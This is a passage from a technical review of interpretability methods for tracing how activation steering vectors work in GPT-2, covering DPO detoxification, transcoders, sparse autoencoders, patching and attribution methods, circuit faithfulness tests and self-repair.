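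A separate measurement does suggest that the MLP blocks are a source of ordinary toxic predictions. Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts that made GPT-2 medium predict a particular swear word and applied the logit lens before and after each MLP block. The largest increases in the word's probability all occurred at MLP layers. This measurement covers only unsteered text, and the logit lens can't show whether an MLP block produced the word itself or decoded something that an earlier head had written.

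### What preference training changes

In the same study, Lee and colleagues traced how training can keep these neurons from activating. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its original version. They built 24,576 pairs of non-toxic and toxic continuations and trained GPT-2 medium until it stopped improving, after about 6,000 pairs.

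Toxicity fell to 0.208, although the weights barely changed. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the toxic value vectors were still present. But the toxic neurons fired less. The residual stream before layer 19 had shifted in a consistent direction, and many prompts no longer activated neuron 770 as a result.

The shift came from the value vectors in the earlier MLP blocks, most of which had unexpectedly moved slightly in the opposite direction to the residual stream. These changes produced the shift because most neurons are inactive on any given input, and GELU gives inactive neurons slightly negative outputs. If a value vector changes by $-d$ and the neuron's output is −0.1, the block writes an extra $+0.1\,d$. Thousands of such changes add up to an offset that keeps the stream away from the toxic keys.

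This offset resembles a steering vector that training has spread over many layers. One could test this by averaging the shift before layer 19, adding it to the original model at that point, and checking whether toxic neurons from layer 19 onward fire less and toxicity falls by a similar amount.

As evidence for their account, the team multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10 in the trained model. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about the original level, and perplexity hardly changed. Multiplying a key $k_j$ by 10 doesn't change the sign of $k_j\cdot x$, so apart from the effect of the bias, the neuron fires in the same region, about ten times as strongly. The team instead interprets the change as enlarging the regions in which the neurons fire. The experiment shows that these neurons can still produce toxic text after DPO, but not that DPO worked by silencing them.

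The training data may also have favoured this explanation. The team generated the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they used to identify toxic neurons, so DPO trained against text selected partly along the probe's direction.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the account directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* Andrew Lee, the lead author of the earlier study, was a co-author. The team set chosen neurons in the original GPT-2 medium to their average activation in the DPO-trained version. If DPO works by silencing toxic neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect.

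Changing the 256 neurons most similar to the probe reproduced 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Changing only the 59 of them whose value vectors decode to toxic words reproduced 19.7%. The shares were even smaller in the three larger models tested.

To find the rest, the team measured how each neuron's average output along the probe changed during DPO. About 58% of the neurons had come to write less toxicity, and the other 42% wrote more. The team divided the 57,501 neurons that wrote less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's average output was positive or negative before DPO. They then added one group after another to the set they changed:

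| Neurons set to their post-DPO average | Approximate number | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.545 |
| Toxic value vector, positive output | 4,000 | 0.407 |
| Also anti-toxic value vector, negative output | 33,000 | 0.216 |
| Also toxic value vector, negative output | 56,000 | 0.194 |
| All four groups | 57,500 | 0.139 |
| For comparison, the full DPO model | all weights | 0.210 |

The largest fall in toxicity comes from neurons that most people would call inactive. An anti-toxic value vector with a slightly negative output adds a little toxicity, and raising the output towards zero removes it. These neurons matter because there are so many of them, and a trace that examines only firing neurons would miss them. In GPT-2 medium, 87.28% of all MLP neurons have a negative average activation, compared with about half in the three larger models.

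This is strong evidence that a small set of toxic neurons can't explain DPO's effect. The evidence that the four groups are a mechanism is weaker, because Yang and colleagues selected neurons whose output had moved in the right direction. Even a random change to all activations would move about half the neurons that way, and changing only those neurons would probably reduce toxicity too. They also found essentially no correlation between a neuron's shift in activation and its similarity to the probe (0.004 in GPT-2 medium), and describe the shifts as largely random. Repeating the test with random shifts of the same size would show how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from the selection.

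Perplexity stayed the same with more than half of the MLP neurons fixed at an average, which is also surprising. But another measure of text quality, the overlap of words with real Wikipedia continuations, fell from 0.193 to 0.170.

The grouping also depends on using a single direction for toxicity. When the team used three directions instead, roughly corresponding to curses, milder insults and sexual terms, 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one and away from another. The probe comes from the last layer, so it may miss what early neurons contribute through later processing.

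The team then used this result to build a steering method that changes the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.203. If each of those roughly 54,000 edits moved the stream by 0.0001 along the probe, the total would be 5.4. In effect, the method adds a small anti-toxic vector at every MLP block. An ordinary steering vector that slightly changes thousands of neurons can have a similar distributed effect, which no short list of neurons would explain.

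The toxicity scores in the two studies aren't directly comparable because they come from different classifiers. Lee and colleagues report a starting toxicity of 0.453 from Perspective API, while Yang and colleagues report 0.545 from Detoxify. Both used GPT-2 medium and the same 1,199 prompts, and their starting perplexities agree, so most of the gap probably comes from the classifier. The scores after DPO are almost identical (0.208 and 0.210), but they represent reductions of 54% and 61%. The two teams also used different DPO training settings.

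### Replace the MLP block with a transcoder

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes even a correct list of them hard to interpret. A transcoder is a wider network that imitates an MLP block using fewer active units. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for GPT-2 small of the form

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

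Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the real block's output, plus a penalty on the total activation. Each unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}$ that it uses to read the input and a decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$ that it writes to the output. Sparse autoencoders have the same form but reconstruct their own input, so they don't describe what the MLP block does to that input.

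The main advantage for tracing is that the direct contribution of an early feature to a later one at the same position is the early feature's activation times $f_{\text{dec}}\cdot f'_{\text{enc}}$, and only the activation depends on the prompt. The same algebra applies to a steering vector, which pushes a feature by $f_{\text{enc}}\cdot\tilde{s}$. If a head copies the vector from position $j$ to position $i$, the push is proportional to $A_{ij}\,f_{\text{enc}}\cdot\text{svv}$, where svv is the head's steering value vector. You can compute everything in this push except the attention weight and the LayerNorm scales without running a prompt. The result would be a list of interpretable features that each head could activate in a later MLP block.

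Transcoders have worked well on a previously studied task in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first, and the MLP block in layer 10 matters for this. Dunefsky and colleagues tested 100 such prompts and found features in that block that respond to certain ranges of years and promote the years that follow. Information about the first year reaches these features through head 9.1. When fewer than 24 units were left active, transcoder features performed better on the task than the same number of MLP neurons.

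Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised all the year tokens about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original block. Their method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't follow a steering vector that acts through queries and keys.

Steering adds another source of error, because transcoders learn from ordinary MLP inputs and a steered input may be unlike any of them. The real change in the block's output is

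$$\Delta m = \Delta\text{TC} + \Delta e$$

where $e$ is the difference between the real output and the transcoder's. A trace should report how much $\Delta e$ contributes to the logit difference. A small error in the unsteered run is not enough, since the error may be much larger when the vector is present.

The same caution applies to cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that they can be used to build a local replacement model that exactly matches the original model's activations on one prompt. Matching on the unsteered prompt doesn't guarantee that the replacement will respond as the original would when you add a steering vector.

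A transcoder can also predict a block's output without using the block's own mechanism, a caveat that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits to interpretability researcher Chris Olah. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found evidence of this in 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, over half of feature activations came from features that nearly duplicate a single neuron. The remaining features varied more between training runs and didn't match the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix describing how its output responds to small changes in its input.

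That second result is especially relevant to steering because steering changes the input. A transcoder could reproduce the block's output on every ordinary text and still change its output incorrectly when the vector is added. These newer models use a different type of MLP block from GPT-2's, so the finding may not apply to GPT-2. The simplest check in GPT-2 small is to add the vector to the input of both the real block and the transcoder and compare how their outputs change.

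### Decompose the steering vector with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can be used to identify what a steering vector contains before later blocks process it. Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, tried this on Turner and colleagues' anger and wedding vectors in GPT-2 XL. Their autoencoders had 131,072 features, with around 60 active on a typical token. Replacing the layer-20 stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06.

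The anger vector gave the clearest result. On the second token of "Anger", the most active feature clearly represented anger but accounted for only 16% of the total feature activation. Adding this feature alone produced more angry words than adding the original vector, for the same damage to ordinary prediction. Much of the original vector therefore seems unnecessary for steering, and tracing the single feature might be considerably simpler.

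The wedding vector, "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly", decomposed less cleanly. Besides two wedding features, the decomposition contained features for " talk", " about", plurals and words ending in "-ly". One of the largest features represented spaces, which had been added to pad the shorter prompt. Removing two space-related directions from the original vector made it steer better and eliminated double spaces from the generated text.

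Keeping only the features that looked relevant produced a notably worse steering vector. Some features from the subtracted prompt were very important, and Conmy and Nanda couldn't explain why. So an interpretable label can't replace testing each feature's effect.

The subtraction also makes it risky to feed a steering vector into an autoencoder. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) did this with a corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B. The strongest feature had an activation of 95.04, but the same feature had an activation of 89.06 when the input was a vector of all zeros. The activations of the strongest features came almost entirely from the autoencoder's biases.

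Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. The encoder's biases offset the large components that all ordinary activations share. The subtraction has removed these components from the steering vector, and rescaling can't restore them.

The autoencoder also cannot represent negative amounts of a feature, because it outputs only zero or a positive number. Slightly over half of the features active on the corrigibility prompts fired more strongly on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should contain negative amounts of them. The autoencoder may activate the wrong feature instead. For example, the steering vector had a negative component along one feature, and the autoencoder activated another that points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82).

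Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two prompts separately and then subtracting their feature activations. This keeps the inputs ordinary and allows negative values. Conmy and Nanda had already used this approach for the wedding pair in GPT-2 XL. The resulting vector was worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones, so it is a reasonable approximation at best. Encoding twice also introduces two reconstruction errors, which may not cancel.

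Lee and Heimersheim found that, in GPT-2, the effect of feature directions on the output depends on how sparse the autoencoder is. Two autoencoders with different sparsity could therefore lead to different interpretations of the same steering vector, so it makes sense to check any important feature in both.

One can trace the vector beyond the injection layer by applying the same procedure to the residual stream before each later MLP block. This means encoding the steered and unsteered streams separately, subtracting the unsteered feature activations from the steered ones, decoding the difference, and adding it to the unsteered stream. If the block's output changes roughly as it did in the steered run, the features contain most of what the block responds to.

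## Find the components that carry the effect

Freezing every attention pattern, or a chosen set of neurons, shows how much of a steering effect depends on that kind of computation. Researchers find which heads and MLP blocks are involved, and how they connect, by using patching, a family of methods originally designed for comparing two prompts.

### One component, one connection, or all connections at once

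Take the Mary-and-John sentence again. To corrupt it, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replace the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as the next word. Activation patching then measures how much each component of GPT-2 small contributes to the difference between the two sentences:

1. Run the model on the normal and the corrupted sentence, and record the output of all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.
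2. Run the normal sentence again, but give one component its output from the corrupted run. Let all later components respond.
3. Record the change in the logit difference, then repeat with the next component.

This takes 156 patched runs per pair of sentences. The result includes everything later components do in response, so it doesn't show where a component's output goes.

Path patching does, because it changes a component's output along only one route. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) traces its use on GPT-2 small to Wang and colleagues. The simplest route is a single connection, or edge, such as the one from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9:

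1. Record the output of 8.6 on both sentences.
2. Run the normal sentence again. When 9.9 computes its query, subtract the normal output of 8.6 from the stream that the query weights read, and add the corrupted output. Everything else reads the unmodified stream.
3. Let 9.9 and all later components run, and record the change in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks between two heads recompute their outputs, so what they call a direct path can pass through an MLP block, unlike in the single-edge version.

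Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The total comes from treating the embedding as a component, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, and ignoring token positions. It includes 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the unembedding. Counting one input per head instead would give 11,611 edges, so a figure such as "1% of the edges" is hard to interpret without knowing the counting convention.

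Testing every edge requires at least 32,491 patched runs per pair of sentences. ACDC, an algorithm introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automates the search. It starts at the output, patches each incoming edge, removes those that change the result by less than a threshold, and works backwards. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC kept 68 edges and found all five types of component in the known circuit for a task in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given year. ACDC is still slow because every test needs its own forward pass.

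Attribution patching replaces these tests with an estimate from gradients:

1. Run the corrupted sentence and record every component's output, $z'_u$.
2. Run the normal sentence, record every output $z_u$, and do one backward pass. This gives the gradient of the logit difference $m$ with respect to every component's input.
3. For each edge from $u$ to $v$, multiply the change in output by the gradient at the receiving end:

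$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v m$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,491 edges. Scoring whole components instead uses the gradient with respect to each component's own output, and takes one line of code in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) tested the edge version on three tasks with known circuits and found that it recovered the circuits better than ACDC on two of them.

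### Two runs on the same tokens

Cheng and colleagues run the same tokens with and without the steering vector, and use the activations from these two runs in place of those from a clean and a corrupted prompt. Any difference between the runs then comes from the vector, whereas two different prompts can also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour.

Components before the injection layer have the same output in both runs, so they drop out. The steering vector itself becomes a component, with an edge to every later input. For a vector added before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, that means 223 edges from the vector and 7,588 edges in total:

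| Method | Two ordinary prompts | Vector added before layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, every component | 156 patched runs | 78 patched runs |
| Path patching, every edge | 32,491 patched runs | 7,588 patched runs |
| Attribution patching, every edge | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |

These figures show the compute needed per prompt, and the patching rows exclude the initial recordings. In GPT-2 small, patching every component on a few hundred prompts takes so little compute that there is little reason to approximate it. The gradient methods become useful for edges, single neurons and GPT-2 XL.

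You can patch in either direction. Resetting a component to its unsteered output during the steered run tests whether the effect needs that component. Installing its steered output in the unsteered run tests whether the component can produce the effect without the others.

The two results can disagree completely. Suppose heads A and B can each raise " wedding" on their own, and having both adds nothing more. Resetting either one changes nothing, but installing either one produces the whole effect. If the effect instead needs both heads, resetting either one removes it, and installing only one does nothing. A trace that patches in only one direction will therefore miss components in one of these cases.

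*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) patched components in both directions in Gemma 3 27B. It injected a vector for a concept such as "bread" at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered yes in 39.0% of trials. Resetting the layer 45 MLP's output to its unsteered average reduced this to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. The same MLP was also the only component whose steered output clearly raised detection when patched into an unsteered run. Together, these two results are much stronger evidence than either would be alone.

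### Average the gradient over rising coefficients

A gradient describes what happens when an activation changes slightly, but steering usually changes activations a lot. That is why GELU's slope gave the wrong sign for the neuron with an input of −1 and a push of +2.

Attention has a similar problem, which GPT-2's attention sinks make worse. Suppose a head gives the first token 97% of its attention and the steered position 3%, and the vector raises the steered position's score by 4. That position's share rises by 60 percentage points, to 63%. The slope of softmax at the starting point predicts a rise of only 12 points, so ordinary attribution patching would greatly underestimate this route's effect. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for what comes after it.

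Hanna and colleagues developed a more general solution, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. With ordinary prompts, these points are blends of the two prompts' token embeddings. With steering, they are simply runs at lower coefficients, as Cheng and colleagues show:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = \left(u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}\right)^\top \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(h + \frac{i-0.5}{T}\,\alpha s\right)$$

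Here $h$ is the unsteered stream at the injection layer, and the dot products are summed over token positions. With $T = 10$, the gradients come from runs at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of the full coefficient. If the vector is added at only one position, as with the wedding vector, then $\alpha s$ is zero at every other position and the rest of the calculation is the same.

The half step in the formula is worth keeping because it makes the estimate more accurate. For the neuron at −1, five points at the middle of each interval give an average slope of 0.5 and a predicted change of 1.0, which is correct. Five points at the end of each interval give a predicted change of 1.23. Cheng and colleagues use midpoints because they require no extra computation and the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

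The steering vector grows exactly in proportion to the coefficient, so the scores of the 223 edges that leave it must add up to the measured change in the logit difference, apart from the error from using a finite number of steps. If they don't, either $T$ is too small or the code has a bug.

EAP-IG is still an approximation to patching. When heads A and B can each produce the whole effect, it typically gives each of them half the credit. This split is reasonable, but it matches neither the result of resetting one head (no effect) nor the result of installing one (the full effect). *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) makes the related criticism that the plain gradient version can miss critical interactions between components.

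Syed and colleagues measured the error of plain attribution patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimated scores correlated only weakly with real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to exaggerate the effects. For the largest outliers, the effect levelled off as the activation approached its corrupted value, so extrapolating from the initial slope gave too high an estimate. The method still found the right edges fairly well, which suggests that the ranking is more reliable than the scores. They suggest using the gradients to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead.

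For steering in GPT-2, it makes sense to shortlist edges with EAP-IG and then patch each one to measure its actual effect. Some low-scoring edges should be patched too, because patching only the shortlist can't show which important edges EAP-IG scored too low.

### Score every token of a longer text

Most circuit studies measure one prediction at the end of a fixed prompt. Steering usually affects a whole response, and the steered and unsteered models write different responses. Cheng and colleagues solve this by feeding both runs the steered response:

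1. Let the steered model write a response, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. Give the prompt and this response to the model with and without the vector, without letting it generate anything.
3. At each position in the response, find the most likely next token in each run. The outcome $m$ is the logit of the steered run's choice minus the logit of the unsteered run's choice.
4. Skip the positions where both runs make the same choice.
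5. Average each edge's score over the remaining positions and over all prompts.

Later tokens can't affect earlier predictions, so the whole response can go through the model in one pass. The team also did the reverse, feeding both runs the unsteered response, and combined the results. They kept only prompts where steering changed the model from refusing to complying or vice versa.

Feeding in the response keeps the inputs identical, but it also changes what the trace measures. Once the text begins with an apology, the unsteered model may well continue with a refusal too. The positions where it does so drop out of the trace, which then concentrates on the positions where the vector changes how the text continues.

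With a topic vector in GPT-2, this way of choosing which positions to skip and which to keep may be less sensible. Steering might change the most likely next token from "and" to a comma, and that position would count as much as one where " wedding" replaces " concert". A better measure might be the total log-probability of a fixed list of wedding words minus that of a list of equally common words for another kind of event. Using a list also avoids the problem that a single chosen word can lose probability to another wedding word as the coefficient grows.

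Cheng and colleagues tested whether their choice of two tokens mattered. The alternative measure uses the whole output distribution. With $P$ as the distribution in a patched run,

$$m = \text{KL}(P_{\text{unsteered}}\,\|\,P) - \text{KL}(P_{\text{steered}}\,\|\,P)$$

This measure rises as the patched run moves away from the unsteered distribution and towards the steered one. An ordinary KL divergence from the unsteered run would also rise if patching made the output strange for unrelated reasons. Circuits found with the two measures were about equally faithful in both models tested. That is reassuring for refusal, where a few opening words largely decide the outcome, but the results may still differ for a topic that can be expressed through dozens of different words.

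A single-token measure can also track the wrong thing. A vector extracted from multiple-choice questions in which "B" is always the kind answer might encode kindness or just the letter B, and a trace of the logit for "B" would look equally convincing in both cases. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) changes which identifier stands for which answer and checks whether steering follows the meaning or the original identifier.

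### Extract a circuit and try to break it

Cheng and colleagues build a circuit of $n$ edges by taking the $n$ highest-scoring edges and deleting any that don't lie on a route from the injection to the output. If fewer than $n$ remain, they start again with one more edge. Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit backwards from the output. Cheng and colleagues report that the two procedures give nearly the same circuits.

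Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score to include edges with a negative effect. Leaving these out would produce a circuit that performs the task better but describes the model less well. In a steering trace, leaving them out would remove every component that counteracts the vector.

The main test of a circuit is faithfulness. Run the model with steering, but let every edge outside the circuit $C$ carry its value from the unsteered run. Then compute

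$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the outcome of ordinary steering and $m(\varnothing)$ the outcome with every edge reset, which is the same as no steering. If steering raises the logit difference from −3 to 1 and the circuit raises it to 0.4, faithfulness is 3.4 / 4 = 0.85. Both teams use 0.85 as their threshold.

An average score of 0.85 could mean that half the prompts score 1.3 and the other half 0.4, since the score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that oppose the effect. It is better to report the spread as well, and to compute the ratio only for prompts where steering has a clear effect, because a small denominator makes the ratio meaningless.

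The next test keeps only the edges outside the circuit, called its complement. If the complement also reproduces the effect, the model has another route outside the circuit. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the complement's faithfulness was near zero at every circuit size, which is good evidence that the circuits weren't missing a separate route.

Their third test used random circuits with twice as many edges, which recovered less than 10% of the effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random circuit leaves out most of the edges into the unembedding. Gemma 2 2B has only 100 of these edges, and the circuit that passed the threshold included about 92 of them. A random circuit of twice the size would include about 20, so it would lose most of the direct contributions to the output regardless of how the middle of the model worked. A fairer control would choose edges at random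 while matching the circuit's number of edges into queries, keys, values, MLP blocks and the unembedding.

Overlap with a published circuit is a poor substitute for these tests. Hanna and colleagues compared the plain and integrated-gradient methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Both methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with those found by hand, but the integrated-gradient circuits were at least as faithful as the plain ones, and often more so. Circuits based on real patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both.

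The same effect can have more than one faithful circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a method that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to remove. In GPT-2, it finds circuits that are as faithful as those found by ACDC or attribution patching, with less than half as many edges. An edge's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the edge does nothing.

The test should also use new prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that scoring edges by KL divergence directly optimises the measure researchers usually use to judge circuits. This is a sensible way to find a faithful circuit, but if researchers select and test the circuit with the same prompts and measure, a high score partly reflects the selection.

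### Split the effect of injection strength among features

EAP-IG multiplies a component's total change by the average gradient, which treats the component as if it changed in proportion to the coefficient, but many components don't. Suppose the output depends on a neuron with a slope of 2 in the first half of the coefficient's range and not at all in the second half, but the neuron starts to fire only in the second half. The average gradient is 1, so if the neuron's output changes by 1 in total, EAP-IG gives it a score of 1. Its true contribution is zero because it didn't change while the output depended on it.

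*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* introduces a method called steering attribution, which avoids this by multiplying the two rates before averaging. For a feature with activation $A_f$, its share of the total change in the outcome is

$$\text{NI}_f = \frac{1}{\Delta m}\int_0^{\alpha} \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial \alpha'}\,d\alpha'$$

The first factor measures how much a change in the feature affects the output, and the second measures how much the feature changes when the coefficient increases slightly. A feature scores high only if both factors are large at the same coefficient. The features come from sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

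The shares add up to 1 if the features form what the paper calls a complete cut, meaning that every route from the vector to the output passes through at least one of them and none of them influences another. All the features of the residual stream at one layer form a complete cut if you include every token position and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The attention heads of a single layer don't, because information can also bypass them through the residual stream.

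Adding up component scores can count the same effect more than once. If a head in layer 7 acts only through a head in layer 9, both can receive full credit for that effect. Scores from several layers can therefore total well over 100% even when each one is calculated correctly.

To follow a route, the method adds a factor for how strongly the later feature responds to the earlier one:

$$\text{EW}_{f\to g} = \frac{1}{\Delta m}\int_0^{\alpha} \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_g}\,\frac{\partial A_g}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial \alpha'}\,d\alpha'$$

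Computing all the feature shares takes about four forward passes for each coefficient in the average, regardless of how many features there are. The edges take more computation, so the researchers computed them only for the most important features.

In Gemma 3 27B, steering attribution again identified the layer-45 MLP as dominant, with layers 38 and 39 contributing early. The most prominent feature in layer 45 normally promotes the answer "No", and the injected vectors suppress it. Ablation had already identified this feature, so the two methods support each other. The result is weak evidence about which layers would matter in GPT-2, because it concerns a chat model reporting on an injection, which the base model didn't do reliably. But the method needs only gradients and sparse autoencoders, both of which are available for GPT-2 small.

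### Choosing heads from unsteered prompts

Some methods look for important components without running the steered model. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) start with pairs of prompts, such as one that asks for an answer in prose and one that asks for the same answer in verse. They run the prose prompt, replace one head's output with its output from the verse prompt, and measure how much more likely the verse response becomes relative to the prose response. They then steer the heads with the largest effects.

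The measure covers two complete responses instead of one token, which suits a property like verse that no single word expresses. The team tested three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters on refusal, sycophancy and verse. Averaged over many settings, including three ways of steering, the success rates were:

| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
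| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Linear probes on each head | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 0.26 |

Patching finds better places to steer than probing, and its gradient approximation works about as well as exact patching. However, successful steering is weak evidence that someone has found the right heads, because on the sycophancy task, steering a random 3% of heads also succeeded every time on the prompts used to build the vectors.

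The method also differs from a steering trace because it finds heads that transmit the difference between two prompts, including heads in early layers. A vector added before layer 6 of GPT-2 small can't act through a head in layer 3, even if that head is important when the model reads the word "verse". The vector may also affect later heads that neither prompt would have affected. If the same late heads rank highly in both analyses, that would suggest that steering works through the heads that ordinary prompts use.

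### Alignment with the vector

A cheaper approach is to look for components whose output points in the direction of the steering vector. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use this to convert steering vectors into permanent changes to the weights. They score each head and each MLP neuron by

$$g_i = \cos\left(v_i,\; W_i\,\mu_i\right)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the component's average input activation, $W_i$ its output weights, and $v_i$ a steering vector extracted from the output of the same attention or MLP block. They strengthen components with high scores and weaken those with strongly negative ones. At matched performance on other tasks, they report a 17.2% improvement in safety over the best steering baseline.

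This is good evidence that the scores are useful for editing, but the scores don't identify the components that carry the effect of a steering vector. The formula doesn't use a steered run, so a component can score highly even if its output is the same with and without the vector.

The cosine also ignores the size of the output, which Sun and colleagues intended because output sizes differ greatly between layers. A head with an output of length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.09 along the vector, while one with length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 adds 2, yet the first head scores much higher. A head that acts by changing another head's query can also be crucial even if its output is at right angles to the vector.

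*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives an example of how the direction of a component's output can mislead. The researchers selected the 200 features whose output most strongly promoted "Yes" over "No", given how active they were. Removing these features had no meaningful effect on how often the model reported an injection, and installing them in unsteered runs did almost nothing. Alignment with a steering vector or an output token can suggest which components to patch, but patching is still needed to test whether they carry the effect.

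### Later heads compensate for a reset one

Resetting an important head may have little effect because later components change their output in response, which researchers call self-repair. The sign of self-repair is that resetting the head changes the logit difference by much less than the head's direct contribution to it.

In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 is part of the explanation. It also lowers the right name's score in the Mary-and-John task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that the head has one main role across ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, 10.7 attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. They could account for 76.9% of the head's impact this way.

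Suppose the prompt already contains " wedding", and steering makes a head in layer 9 raise the " wedding" logit by 2.0. Head 10.7 might respond by lowering it by 0.6. Resetting the layer-9 head removes both changes, so the logit falls by only 1.4, which is 30% less than the layer-9 head contributed directly.

Copy suppression requires an earlier copy of the word to attend to, so it is easy to test for by running the same trace on matched prompts with and without " wedding". If the gap between direct and total effect shrinks when the word is absent, copy suppression is a likely cause.

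Copy suppression explains only part of self-repair. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of self-repair to it in one narrow task, and Rushing and Nanda found that the final LayerNorm accounts for another part. To separate the two, you can reset the layer-9 head while holding head 10.7 at its steered output, then repeat the test with the final LayerNorm scale fixed as well. To find other heads that compensate, you can compare every later component's output before and after the reset and look for those that moved towards the target word. Resetting these candidates together with the original head should then have a larger effect than the separate results suggest.

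### Patching a single direction can open a dormant route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction can create an effect by a route the model wasn't using. The same can happen when you patch along the steering vector, for example to test whether the effect still travels in that direction at layer 9.

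Take two perpendicular directions of unit length. Direction $a$ differs between the two runs (1 in one, −1 in the other), but nothing later reads it. Direction $b$ strongly affects the output, but it is 0 in both runs. Now patch along the diagonal between them, $d = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The first run has a value of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $d$ and the second has $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so patching adds

$$\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) d = -(a+b)$$

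The value along $b$ changes from 0 to −1, a value that occurred in neither run, and this changes the output. The experimenter concludes that $d$ carries the feature, although the part that differs between the runs has no effect and the output changed because of $b$, which is the same in both runs.

The paper reports real examples, including one in the Mary-and-John task. One of its tests splits the direction into the part that changes the output of the next weights and the part that doesn't, then patches only the first part. If the effect disappears, the original result depended on combining the two.

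*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. It also argues that the examples found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Tracing a steering vector doesn't require settling the dispute over the definition. Patching a head's whole output avoids this particular problem because the patched value occurred in one of the runs. If patching a single direction is unavoidable, it is worth checking whether the resulting values along other important directions stay within the range of the two runs.

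Whether the vector has a component along $b$ also depends on how the experimenter made it. A difference of averages has none if $b$ is the same in both sets of prompts, but a vector trained by gradient descent may have one, because training selects for whatever changes the output.

### Activations that no text would produce

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that steering can move activations outside the range that any input produces, even along directions in which activations are the same for every input. A trace of a run steered this way might correctly describe how the vector controls GPT-2 but reveal nothing about how GPT-2 normally handles weddings.

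The same paper partly answers this by fitting steering within its formal theory of causal explanation, as long as the explanation is about steering interventions. Learning how the network ordinarily reasons also requires patching between runs on real inputs. For a GPT-2 trace, this means repeating the patching with prompts that do and don't mention weddings, and claiming a shared mechanism only for components that matter in both experiments.

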